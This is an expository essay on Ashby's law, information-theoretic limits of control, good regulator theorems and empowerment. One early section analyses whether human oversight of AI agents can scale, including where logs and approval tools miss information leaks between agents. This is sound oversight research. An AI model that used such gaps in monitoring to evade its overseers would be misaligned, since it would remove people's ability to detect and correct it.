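*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between two kinds of variety. **Intrinsic variety** is what a system can do, and **effective variety** is what it will do, given how it makes decisions. If a heater could warm a room in a blizzard but its settings never let it run at full power, its effective variety is smaller than its intrinsic variety. The paper argues that Ashby's law refers to effective variety. The entropy version of the law supports this reading, because it depends on the responses a controller actually makes.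 Using many responses is still not enough, though, as the randomly turned dial shows.

The distinction matters whenever we judge a controller by its equipment. An override button that a supervisor never presses adds only to intrinsic variety. Timing matters too. In another of Chin and colleagues' examples, a thermostat that checks the temperature once a year can't control a room, however powerful its heater.

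### Must human oversight of AI agents fail?

In 2026 several papers used the law to argue that people cannot oversee AI agents, or cannot do so unaided. For example, an agent that picks one of ten actions at each of twenty steps can follow 10²⁰ courses, or about 66 bits of variety. A hundred such agents acting independently have about 6,640 bits. A person who approves or rejects each agent's run supplies at most 100 bits.

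Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) state the conclusion most strongly in *The CASE Framework*, a proposal for governing companies' AI agents. They argue that the variety of agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with the number of agents, their tools and their autonomy, while a person's capacity stays fixed, so unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". Automated deployment makes the problem worse because companies can launch agents faster, which soon gives the same people more agents to supervise.

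One of Ashby's exercises has the same structure. A general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers report to him, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of the enemy's 10 million, so he cannot regulate against everything the enemy might do.

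According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), agents can act at superhuman speed and scale, and traditional tools such as kill switches and rollbacks may not work on them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says that nobody can list all of an agent's possible action sequences and failures in advance, because agents are meant to work without step-by-step instructions.

The mathematics in *The CASE Framework* is weaker than its conclusion. Its first formula requires that

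H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

where H(O) is the variety of the oversight system and H(A) is the entropy of the agents' behaviour. The right-hand side is the mutual information between the two, which can never exceed H(O). Every possible oversight system therefore meets the requirement, including a person who approves everything, for whom both sides are zero. A second formula, which an oversight system can fail, requires that

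V(human) × G ≥ V(agents)

where G is the gain from aids such as automated triage and summaries. But this counts all the variety in the agents' behaviour, whether or not it affects anything the overseer cares about.

Ashby's law doesn't require a controller to match all of that variety. Another of his exercises describes a ship whose bridge can signal one of nine speeds every five seconds and set the wheel to one of fifty positions every second. Together these carry about 6.3 bits per second, and experience shows that this is normally enough to keep a ship safe. The sea can be in vastly more states than the bridge has commands, but most of the differences between those states don't call for a different response. Similarly, suppose an agent has 1,024 possible courses of action, or 10 bits, in four equal groups, and all the courses in a group have the same effect on the outcomes of concern.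 Then k is 256, and with four responses the minimum number of bits left uncontrolled is 10 − 8 − 2 = 0. Chin and colleagues make the related point that a shepherd with a dog can control where a flock goes without controlling each sheep.

An overseer can also reduce the variety by restricting what agents may do. If an agent has no access to a bank account, none of its possible action sequences can directly move money out of it, so nobody has to review them for that. A working stop command gives every possible behaviour the same outcome, a stopped agent, but it is hard to know when to use the command and to do so in time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, points out that an agent that asks a person only after taking an irreversible action has notified them but given them no control. The overseer then has too little time, and having more responses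 available would not help.

According to *Regulating AI Agents*, even effective oversight can undermine agents' ability to work autonomously, which is the main reason for using them. Chin and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between variety and alignment, by which they mean how well a part's goals serve those of the whole. A delivery company that gives its drivers more discretion can handle more situations, but the drivers also have more ways to act against the company's goals.

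Tools can supply many of the remaining responses. Ashby describes a water bath that may face one of three disturbances each minute: a cold draught, sunshine or a cold object. Over 400 minutes there are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of disturbances, or about 634 bits of variety, and a controller's sequence of responses needs at least as much variety to deal with all of them. A person could sit beside the bath and respond every minute, or build a machine that gives the correct response to each disturbance. There are only 27 ways to assign one of three responses to each of three disturbances, so choosing the right machine takes 4.75 bits, and the machine then supplies the 634 bits of variety in the responses.

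One rule can cover an enormous number of action sequences, which seems to me the best answer to the claim that combinatorial growth defeats human oversight. But this works only when the same few kinds of disturbance recur. If an agent's failures are new each time, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests some will be, no one can choose the right rule beforehand. Ashby also points out that making a regulator is itself regulation, so the overseer still has to know enough to choose a good one.

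*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes how such tools might work. Software traces which of an agent's planned actions depend on one another, holds those that need a person's approval, and lets the rest continue. People confirm high-impact actions beforehand and can undo others where technically possible. This leaves people with far fewer decisions, but the software has to identify correctly which actions need approval.

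Filtering can also discard information the overseer needs. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, gives the example of two agents in one organization, one permitted to read confidential files about a deal and the other permitted to send messages to a trading desk. A log can show that each agent did only what it was permitted to do, without showing whether information from the files reached the desk. An overseer who sees only logs of this kind can't respond differently to a leak and to innocent messages, no matter how many logs they see or what powers they have.

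After these replies, the strong argument still holds against one arrangement, in which a person without tools tries to respond separately to everything that many unrestricted agents might do. Telukunta and colleagues limit their claim to unaided oversight, and they recommend many of the same remedies, including restricting access to tools and passing only difficult cases to people. They also make the stronger demand that a company calculate the agents' peak variety and treat any shortfall in oversight as a reason not to deploy. The company can't calculate that variety until someone decides which behaviours to count as different, and two reasonable choices could give results that differ by thousands of bits.

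The other papers make more modest claims. Janssen applies the law to one-off audits of agents that keep producing new behaviour, and calls the application qualitative, "not an information-theoretic proof". Chin and colleagues do not quantify variety, and they caution that it often involves more than anyone can measure, especially in social systems. Telukunta and colleagues criticize earlier applications of Ashby's law to AI governance for being qualitative, and offer their formulas as an improvement.

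Li and Lu (2026), in *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, do propose a formula for the variety that oversight must cover:

log₂(1 + MS)

Here M is the size of the space of tasks, and S is capability on a scale from 0 to 1. With M = 1,023, raising capability from 0.5 to 1 increases the requirement only from 9 bits to 10. Li and Lu conclude that the upper limit on the oversight required depends on the range of tasks an agent may perform, not on its capability. This follows partly from their definitions, since capability can't exceed 1. If a more capable agent finds kinds of behaviour that nobody had included in the task space, M has to grow. They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the formula being right. They also argue that a system can become capable while oversight of it fails, but acknowledge that nobody has yet measured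 a deployed system in that state.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring oversight more directly, by recording whether people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, how much mental effort this takes, and how well the system recovers. An evaluator can measure all of these without counting how many things an agent might do.

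## How much does a controller gain from what it observes?

The entropy version of Ashby's law limits a controller by the information its responses share with the disturbances. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) compares two kinds of control. **Open-loop** control acts without information about the system's current state, like a heater on a timer. **Closed-loop** control uses that information, like a heater with a thermostat. Touchette and Lloyd show that the extra uncertainty a controller can remove by observing the system is at most the information it uses.

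### The Touchette-Lloyd bound

Let X be the state of the system before the controller acts, C the action and X′ the state afterwards. Then

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

The left-hand side is the entropy the controller removes. ΔH_open is the most entropy an open-loop controller with the same actions could remove. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the action and the initial state, which is zero for an open-loop controller.

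A proof in a later paper by Touchette and Lloyd, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), starts by fixing one action c and considering only the occasions when the controller takes it. On those occasions it does the same thing whatever the state, just as an open-loop controller would, although it starts from the narrower range of states that led it to choose c. It can therefore remove at most ΔH_open, so H(X′|c) ≥ H(X|c) − ΔH_open. Averaging over the actions gives

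H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open

As in the derivation of Ashby's bound, H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C). The controller can therefore remove at most H(X) − H(X|C) + ΔH_open of entropy, which equals I(X;C) + ΔH_open. If no fixed action can reduce entropy, ΔH_open is zero and the bound has the same form as Ashby's.

In the simplest example, a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. Without observing the bit, the controller can't reduce the uncertainty, because a flipped random bit is still random. If the controller copies the bit first and flips it only when the copy is 1, the result is always 0. The controller has then used 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of entropy, which is the most the bound allows.

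If the copy is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the final bit is 1 with probability 0.1 and has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The controller then has 0.53 bits of information about the original bit and removes 0.53 bits of entropy. But if the original bit was 1 only 10 per cent of the time, the same sensor and rule remove no entropy. The final bit is still 1 with probability 0.1, even though the controller's action carries 0.21 bits of information about the original bit.

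Touchette and Lloyd define a controller's efficiency as the entropy it removes beyond what open-loop control would, divided by the information it uses. The efficiency can depend on the control rule as well as the sensor. Suppose a room's temperature varies around its target with a standard deviation of 2 °C, the thermometer's errors have the same standard deviation, and both are normally distributed. The thermometer then supplies half a bit of information. A controller that corrects by the full measured deviation replaces the room's deviation with the thermometer's equally large error, so it removes no entropy. A controller that corrects by half the measured deviation reduces the standard deviation to 1.41 °C. This removes half a bit of entropy, so its efficiency is 1.

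### A five-bit guessing game

Suppose a computer picks a five-bit string at random and a player enters a guess. If the guess is right, the computer outputs 00000. If it is wrong, the computer outputs the string it picked. The player wants to make the output as predictable as possible.

A player who sees nothing can do no better than always guess the same string, such as 11111. The output is then 00000 with probability 2/32, never 11111, and each of the other thirty strings with probability 1/32. Its entropy is 4.94 bits, slightly less than the original 5. A player who sees the first few bits can copy them and fill in the rest with ones.

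| Bits seen | Final entropy (bits) | Entropy removed (bits) | Added by the last bit seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | – |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.83 |

Each extra bit doubles the chance of a correct guess, and later bits remove far more entropy than earlier ones. The fifth bit alone removes 2.83 bits. Touchette and Lloyd's summary of their result, that each bit gathered can remove at most one additional bit of entropy, is true of the total but not of each successive bit.

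### Any starting point

A blind player removes only 0.06 bits in this game, but ΔH_open is 1 bit because it measures the largest reduction a blind player could achieve from any initial distribution, not just the one in this game. If the computer picked only between 00000 and 11111, with equal probability, a blind guess of 11111 would always produce 00000 and remove the whole bit of uncertainty.

The open-loop term in the bound has to be the best result over all starting distributions. To see why, suppose a wrong guess now produces one of the 31 strings other than 00000 at random, and the computer picks between just two strings. A player who sees which one it picked uses 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of entropy. A blind player guesses wrong half the time and leaves 3.48 bits, an increase of 2.48. If the open-loop term were the best result from this start alone, the bound would limit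 the player who sees the string to removing −2.48 + 1 = −1.48 bits, but that player removes 1 bit. Over all starting distributions the term is 0, because a blind player does best when the string is already certain and there is no entropy to remove. The bound then correctly gives 1 bit.

This definition makes the bound weaker as a measure of what a controller knows. Suppose a machine has one of eight equally likely faults, each needing a different repair, and a technician always makes the right one. That takes 3 bits of information. But if the machine has an off switch, someone who knows nothing about the fault can also remove all 3 bits of uncertainty by switching the machine off. ΔH_open is then at least 3 bits, so the bound no longer implies that the technician knows anything about the fault.

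### Inferring information from results

The bound also gives a minimum for how much information a controller uses. If a controller removes more entropy than ΔH_open, its actions must share at least the difference in information with the initial state. For example, someone who watches only the strings going in and coming out of the original game could see that a player removes 2.17 bits. Since ΔH_open is 1 bit, the player must have at least 1.17 bits of information about the initial string, and it actually has 4.

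An observer who can change the conditions learns more. If the observer has the computer pick only strings that end in 1, the same player always guesses correctly and removes 4 bits, which implies at least 3 bits of information. If the rules punish wrong guesses, ΔH_open is 0 and the same test implies at least 4 bits, which is the true amount.

Sharing information with the initial state does not mean that a controller reduces entropy. A player who sees all five bits and enters the opposite of each one has 5 bits of mutual information with the initial state but removes no entropy. Mutual information is also a weak form of knowledge. The metal strip in an old thermostat shares information with the temperature because it bends as the temperature changes, but few people would say that the strip has a model of the room.

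### Do good controllers need models?

Conant and Ashby made a stronger claim in 1970, that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". As *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states the theorem behind this claim, the simplest regulators that minimize the entropy of the outcome must be a "homomorphic image" of the system. In practice, this means that the regulator always responds the same way to the same state of the system.

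This is much less than most people mean by a model. A heater that is on below 20 °C and off above it could qualify, and so could a regulator that always does the same thing, if that is optimal. The theorem doesn't cover every good regulator, since one that chooses at random between two equally good responses is optimal but not as simple as possible. It also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports criticisms that the original definitions of "model" and "goodness" are loose and that the proof doesn't clearly establish the headline claim.

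Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, prove a version of the good regulator theorem for agents with limited senses and a memory. If such an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an outside observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses more. The theorem guarantees only that this interpretation is possible, and a different one with a simpler model might make more sense.

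*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that one can recover the probabilities governing an environment from the choices of an agent that is sufficiently capable of achieving many different goals. For example, suppose a robot's push opens a certain door 70 per cent of the time. A tester gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways: press a red button and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or press a blue button and then have it open more than k times. If the robot is good at achieving goals, it presses blue when k is small and red when k is large. It switches when k is near 70, so the tester can infer that a push opens the door about 70 per cent of the time.

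The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and that the agent sees the state and doesn't act at random. The agent must achieve every goal of up to n steps with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. If an action leads from one state to another with probability P, the tester can then estimate P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

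For P = 1/2, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error limit is about 0.11. Reducing it to 0.011 takes goals of about 5,000 steps. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. With the same n and δ, the limit for an event of probability 0.001 is 0.0067, almost seven times that probability, so the agent may know little about how likely the event is. Richens and colleagues also prove that the method can't work for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action, because even perfect choices by such an agent don't usefully narrow the range of possible probabilities.

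*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random or see only part of the environment. The estimates are less accurate for agents that act at random, and δ must be below 1/2. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

Being good at a single goal requires much less information. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an observer who knows nothing in advance about an environment with n states and m actions. They calculate how much the observer learns about the environment from seeing the best policy for some reward. By symmetry, each action is equally likely to be best in each state, so the observer learns n log₂ m bits. With ten states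 and four actions, this is 20 bits, while a full description of the environment needs 360 separate probabilities.

Given these results, we can reasonably expect an agent that can steer toward many distant goals to have a lot of information about its environment. The theorem of Richens and colleagues shows that this information is present in the agent's choices, whatever mechanism produces them. The results don't show that the agent consults anything like a map.

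### Keeping an unstable system steady

An unstable system keeps generating new uncertainty, so its controller has to keep observing. Suppose any error in the tilt of a balancing robot doubles every tenth of a second. If the tilt is known to within a range of one degree, a tenth of a second later the range has grown to two degrees. One bit of information, identifying which half of the range the tilt is in, reduces it to one degree again. If the controller gets less than one bit every tenth of a second, the uncertainty grows until the robot falls over.

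If errors grow by a factor λ at each step, the controller needs log₂ λ bits per step. A linear system can have several such factors, called eigenvalues, one for each independent direction in which an error can grow or shrink. The data-rate theorem says that a controller can stabilize the system only if it receives information at a rate R of at least

R_min = Σ log₂ |λᵢ|, over all i with |λᵢ| > 1

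and that any rate above R_min is enough. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) notes that researchers have proved versions of this under a variety of assumptions. For example, if a system has eigenvalues 2, 1.5 and 0.5, then

R_min = log₂ 2 + log₂ 1.5 = 1 + 0.58 = 1.58 bits per step

The third direction adds nothing to the information the controller needs, because errors in it die out without correction. At ten steps a second, the total is about 16 bits a second.

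Hagihara and Nair's *Two Extensions of Topological Feedback Entropy* proves a similar result for nonlinear systems, including some whose state the controller can't fully observe. The paper defines the rate at which a system generates information relevant to keeping it within a target region. The controller can keep the system in that region if the channel from the sensor carries information faster than this rate, but not if the channel is slower.

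If the channel is noisy, its capacity must still be at least log₂ λ, but this doesn't guarantee good control, according to *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*. If no message can get through the channel with complete certainty, the probability of a large deviation falls no faster than a power of its size, so large deviations remain fairly common.

The Touchette-Lloyd bound gives the same kind of limit. When every available action makes errors grow, ΔH_open is negative, and the controller needs information just to keep the entropy from rising. Touchette and Lloyd simulated this with the logistic map, a simple equation that can produce chaos. At one setting, errors grow on average by a factor of 1.5 per step, or 0.59 bits. To keep the system within an interval of width 0.01, the controller must measure the system's position to within about 0.0066. In simulations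 of about 10,000 trajectories, the entropy fell quickly after the controller was switched on, then levelled off above its minimum possible value.

A task's data rate is the minimum rate at which any successful controller must get information from its observations, so it could help show that a system is too poorly informed to do the task. The rate doesn't measure how much the task matters. For example, balancing a broom on one's hand may require more bits per second than steering an oil tanker.

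### Predictable is not the same as desired

Entropy reduction, like divergence, does not depend on the goal. If the one-bit controller is meant to produce 0 but its sensor is always wrong, it always produces 1 and still removes 1 bit of entropy.

A controller can also achieve its aim by adding entropy. Someone who shuffles a new pack of cards thoroughly takes it from one known order to any of 52! equally likely ones. This raises the entropy by about 226 bits, so the shuffler scores −226 despite succeeding. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that control takes more than limiting entropy, but call the ability to limit it a prerequisite. This is reasonable for keeping a machine stable, but not for shuffling cards or generating passwords. Wentworth's account of utility as description length allows for such goals because it also counts how far the outcomes are from the desired distribution.

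Others have tried to replace entropy with a general measure of cost. Bania (2019), in *Information based approach to stochastic control problems*, proves that closed-loop control can lower the cost by at most ρ(I) compared with the best open-loop control. Here I is the mutual information between the controller's actions and the states the system passes through, and ρ is a nondecreasing function with ρ(0) = 0. This confirms that a controller can't beat the best open-loop control without information. But the proof defines ρ(I) as the largest reduction that any strategy with at most I bits can achieve, so finding ρ requires solving the control problem.

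The value of a bit can vary greatly between problems. In the room with the inaccurate thermometer, let the cost be the squared deviation from the target, which averages 4 without control. A controller with I bits of information can reduce this average to 4 × 2^(−2I) at best. The first bit can therefore reduce it from 4 to 1, but the second only from 1 to 0.25, whereas in the guessing game the last bit was worth the most. Bania also derives a general bound for squared costs, but the derivation assumes that the open-loop term can use the actual starting distribution. The game with punished guesses shows that this assumption does not always hold.

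A bit of information has no fixed value in utility. If a safe has 1,000 possible combinations and contains £1,000, a blind guess is worth £1 on average. Learning the combination takes about 10 bits and raises this to £1,000. If the safe contains £1 million, the same 10 bits are worth a thousand times as much. Taking the best case over all starting distributions, as the Touchette-Lloyd bound does, makes the comparison useless, because one possible start is a safe whose combination is certain to be 123. Someone who always tries 123 would open that safe without looking, so the bound would mean only that nobody can do better than a person who already has the combination.

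If a controller always achieves its goal, we can still find a lower limit on the information it needs without setting a penalty for each bit. A blind controller that chooses its action at random has some probability p of success in each possible state. We average log₂(1/p) over the states, and the lowest average that any blind controller can reach is the limit. The best blind technician chooses each of the eight repairs with probability 1/8, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits, exactly what the real technician needs. The off switch no longer affects the answer, because switching the machine off doesn't repair it.

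## How much could an agent influence its future?

The bounds on control in the previous section concern the information a controller gets from the world, while empowerment measures the information that flows from an agent's actions to what happens next. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) defines empowerment as the channel capacity between the agent's actions, which are the input, and the later reading of its sensor, which is the output.

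They wanted a single measure of how good a situation is for any organism or robot, because designers of adaptive systems usually have to write a new utility function for each task. They noticed that very different creatures seek similar advantages. A high-ranking chimpanzee has more choice of mates, a rich person can do more things, and a good Othello player tries to keep many moves available. Their advice to an agent with no particular task is "everything else being equal, keep your options open". The survey *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open.

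For one step, the empowerment of an agent in state s is

E(s) = max I(A; S′), over all distributions p(a)

where A is the action and S′ is the next sensor reading. For n steps it is

Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁…Aₙ; Sₙ), over all distributions of action sequences

Empowerment treats each sequence of n actions as a single action and uses only the sensor reading after the last one. Because it is a channel capacity, it doesn't depend on what the agent actually does.

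### Three small cases

If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. Suppose an agent on a 3-by-3 grid can move in four directions or stay put, and stays where it is if it moves into a wall. From a corner it can reach three cells, including its own, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. From the middle of a side it is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and from the centre it is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a 10-by-10 maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the other cells.

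Noise reduces empowerment. Suppose a switch has two positions, and 10 per cent of the time the light does the opposite of what it should. By symmetry, the best input distribution uses both positions equally often, so the empowerment is 0.53 bits, by the same calculation as for the controller whose copy of a bit was wrong 10 per cent of the time. Empowerment also depends on the kind of failure. If a warning lamp came on in those cases, instead of the light doing the opposite, the agent would know when the switch had failed, and its empowerment would be 0.9 bits.

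An agent has an empowerment of 0 when its choice of action doesn't change the probability of any outcome. This is true of an agent with a hundred buttons that aren't connected to anything, and of one with a hundred buttons that all start the same slot machine. The machine's results vary, but their probabilities are the same whichever button the agent presses.

### Computing the capacity

When results are uncertain, using every action equally often may not be the best choice. The usual way to find the best distribution is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Suppose a lamp is on, and it has an "on" button that always leaves it on and an "off" button that works half the time. The algorithm, as Salge and colleagues describe it, has four steps:

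1. Start with equal probabilities for all actions. Here each button has probability 1/2, so the lamp stays on with probability 3/4.
2. For each action, calculate the divergence of its results from the average results. This is log₂(1 ÷ 3/4) = 0.42 bits for "on" and 0.21 bits for "off".
3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its divergence, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. "On" rises to 0.54 and "off" falls to 0.46.
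4. Recalculate the divergences and average them, using the new probabilities, to estimate the capacity. Repeat from step 3 until the estimate hardly changes.

The estimate is 0.311 bits with equal probabilities, rises to 0.317 bits after one round, and approaches 0.322 bits as the probability of "on" approaches 60 per cent. At that point both buttons have the same divergence, so shifting probability from one to the other would not increase the estimate.

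The algorithm takes a lot of computation because there are so many action sequences. With five actions, there are about 9.8 million sequences of ten steps and 95 trillion of twenty. The algorithm needs the probability of every result of every sequence, and it has to run again for each starting state. According to *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by the number of actions, which limits the horizon in practice.

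If there is no noise, one can merge action sequences that lead to the same state. This doesn't help much when there are too many states to list, and the number of states can grow as fast as the number of sequences. For example, a world with thirty independent on/off switches has more than a billion states.

Some methods reduce the computation needed. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes keeping only the action sequences that contribute most, and proposes estimating empowerment from a sample. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm as too slow for a robot to use while operating, and proposes an approximation for continuous systems. These methods produce estimates of the capacity, and their accuracy depends on what they leave out.

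### Reacting along the way

The n-step definition is open-loop, meaning the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions before it starts. It can therefore underestimate the influence of an agent that can react to what it observes. Suppose a gust of wind leaves a lever up or down at random, and the agent then chooses whether to flip it. As with Touchette and Lloyd's random bit, a blind flip leaves the odds unchanged, so an agent that decides before the gust has no influence over the final position, but one that looks at the lever first can put it in either position.

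Once the agent can react to what it observes, plain mutual information between its actions and observations no longer measures its influence. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives an example in which a dealer draws cards and stacks them on a table while a robot waves left for each red card and right for each black one. After k cards, the stack contains up to k bits of information about how the robot waved, although the waving had no effect on the cards.

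Directed information separates the two directions of influence:

I(A→O) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) builds on Philippe Capdepuy's closed-loop definition of empowerment as the largest directed information that any agent in a given class could achieve. The class can include agents that react to what they observe. Directed information is a sum in which each term is the information that the actions so far give about the next observation, beyond what the earlier observations already gave. Under this definition, the lever gives 1 bit, because once the result of the gust is known, the agent's choice determines the final position. The waving robot scores zero, because anyone who had watched the cards would already know what was in the stack.

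In *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) used a simulated "windy bridge" to test the effect of feedback. A robot starts in a narrow area on the left, and a bridge three steps long leads across water to a large open area on the right. At each step, the wind may push the robot to a random neighbouring square. If it falls into the water, it can never do anything again.

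Many action sequences fixed in advance end with the robot in the water, so open-loop empowerment falls as the robot approaches the middle of the bridge and rises again only on the far side. A robot that always moves toward higher empowerment therefore stays on the left. When the calculation includes the robot's ability to correct its course after a gust, empowerment rises steadily across the bridge, and a robot following the same rule reaches the open area. Without wind, the two calculations give identical results.

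The measure in this experiment, process empowerment, differs from directed information. It is the most information that the actions and intermediate observations can together give about the final observation, so it includes some effects of chance. Suppose a coin lands at random in the first step and then stays where it is. The intermediate observation predicts the final one perfectly, so even an agent that can't touch the coin scores 1 bit. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they have no equally convenient algorithm for a version that excludes noise. Part of the difference they found on the bridge may therefore come from the wind rather than the robot's control.

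### Real and believed control

An agent that calculates its own empowerment needs a model of what its actions do, and the model may be wrong. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, call the result **objective empowerment** if the calculation uses the true probabilities, and **subjective empowerment** if it uses the agent's beliefs. Someone who wrongly believes a disconnected switch works has 1 bit of subjective empowerment and no objective empowerment. The reverse is true of someone who wrongly believes a working switch is disconnected.

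Active inference is a theory from neurobiology in which agents act on explicit beliefs and preferences. Wilson and colleagues simulate such an agent in a T-shaped maze, where it can go left, go right or visit a cue. Cheese is equally likely to be in either arm, and the other arm gives a shock. An agent that enters an arm can't leave. The cue is an arrow pointing to the cheese.

At the start, going left and going right have the same predicted result, an even chance of cheese or a shock. They therefore count as one option, and visiting the cue counts as another, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If it enters an arm, its empowerment drops to 0. If it visits the cue first, each of its three actions has a different, predictable result, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

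The arrow changes what the agent knows, not the maze itself. An observer who could see the cheese would calculate 1.58 bits from the start. But Wilson and colleagues gave the agent the correct probabilities, so by their definitions its subjective and objective empowerment are always equal. "True probabilities" is therefore an incomplete description, because the probabilities depend on how much of the current state one takes as known. Salge and colleagues report that, averaged over the possible states, empowerment calculated with more knowledge of the state is never lower than empowerment calculated with less.

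Wilson and colleagues also distinguish what an agent could do from what its preferences leave open. A footballer in front of an open goal could send the ball in many directions but will almost certainly shoot. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) use the term **effective empowerment** for the mutual information that a particular way of behaving achieves, without maximizing over possible behaviors. An agent that always does the same thing has no effective empowerment, just as a thermostat dial that nobody turns has no mutual information with the temperature. Effective empowerment is therefore a poor measure of impact, because an agent determined to do one thing can change the world a great deal and still score zero.

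Wilson and colleagues suggest that, for AI governance, agents with zero empowerment respond only to physical constraints, and that control has to shift toward shaping an agent's preferences as its empowerment rises. The maze gives little support for this. The same agent's empowerment goes from 1 bit to 1.58 bits and then to 0 as it visits the cue and takes the cheese, and it seems unlikely that each move calls for a different kind of governance.

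### Several agents

If several agents share an environment, each can interfere with the others' control. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat the other agents' actions as noise. In the simplest case, an agent can vary a quantity with variance P, its sensor has noise of variance N, and both are normally distributed. Its empowerment is then

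½ log₂ (1 + P/N)

With P = 3 and N = 1 this is 1 bit. If a second agent's actions add 2 to the noise, it falls to ½ log₂(1 + 3/3) = 0.5 bits. The first agent's actions likewise add noise for the second, so the method updates each agent's distribution of actions in turn until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could gain by changing its own distribution alone. To keep the calculation manageable, Shah and colleagues treat actions as small disturbances to what the system would do by itself.

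In one simulation, an elastic tendon joins two pendulums, and each agent controls the torque on one of them. When each agent maximizes its own empowerment and one is much stronger, the stronger agent tends to balance its pendulum upright and restrain the other. If their strengths are similar, both can balance their pendulums. When one agent maximizes the other's empowerment instead of its own, the other can balance its pendulum with less torque than it would otherwise need.

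A second simulation has 125 agents that tend to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. If they only follow this tendency, they all end up heading the same way, and their average empowerment falls. When each agent also maximizes its control over its own heading, the flock splits into two streams moving in opposite directions.

These results come from simple simulated systems, but empowerment depends on other agents by definition. A stronger neighbour can lower an agent's empowerment even if the agent itself does not change. An empowerment score from testing an agent alone may therefore be wrong for the same agent among others.

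### Plasticity

Abel and colleagues reverse the direction of empowerment to define **plasticity**, the directed information from an agent's observations to its actions, which measures how much the observations influence the actions. As with empowerment, one can calculate plasticity for a particular environment or take the maximum over a set of environments. The environment produces the agent's observations, so the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the environment's plasticity equals the agent's empowerment. If Alice and Bob play poker and each observes only the other's actions, Alice's empowerment is Bob's plasticity.

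Abel and colleagues prove that there is a trade-off between the two quantities. Here, empowerment means the influence that a particular agent exerts, without maximizing over other agents. The directed information from actions to observations, plus the directed information from observations to actions, equals the total mutual information between them. That total can't exceed the entropy of either sequence. Over n actions and n observations, therefore,

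empowerment + plasticity ≤ n × log₂ m

where m is the number of possible actions or the number of possible observations, whichever is smaller. With two of each, the limit over ten steps is 10 bits. An agent that exerts 7 bits of influence on its observations can receive at most 3 bits of influence from them. (The published formula gives a window from step a to step b a length of b − a, which is one step too short. For a single step, it would rule out any influence at all.)

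In one example, a mouse lives in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and a coin toss determines whether the light is on. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, and in the rooms between, it gives partial control. The mouse can learn the most about the coin where it has no control over the light, and nothing about it where it has complete control.

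The trade-off between empowerment and plasticity applies only over the same period, so an agent can alternate between learning and acting. It also matters only when the agent is near the limit on their sum. With 1,024 possible actions and 1,024 possible observations, that limit is 10 bits per step, so an agent could have 4 bits of each at every step without reaching it.

Plasticity also differs somewhat from the ability to learn. In a deterministic environment, every agent's plasticity is zero, because the agent's actions determine its observations, so the observations add no information. A student reading a fixed textbook would have no plasticity in this sense, even if the book changed what they did next. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that this is puzzling and suggest that measuring the influence on an agent's memory or beliefs could avoid the problem.

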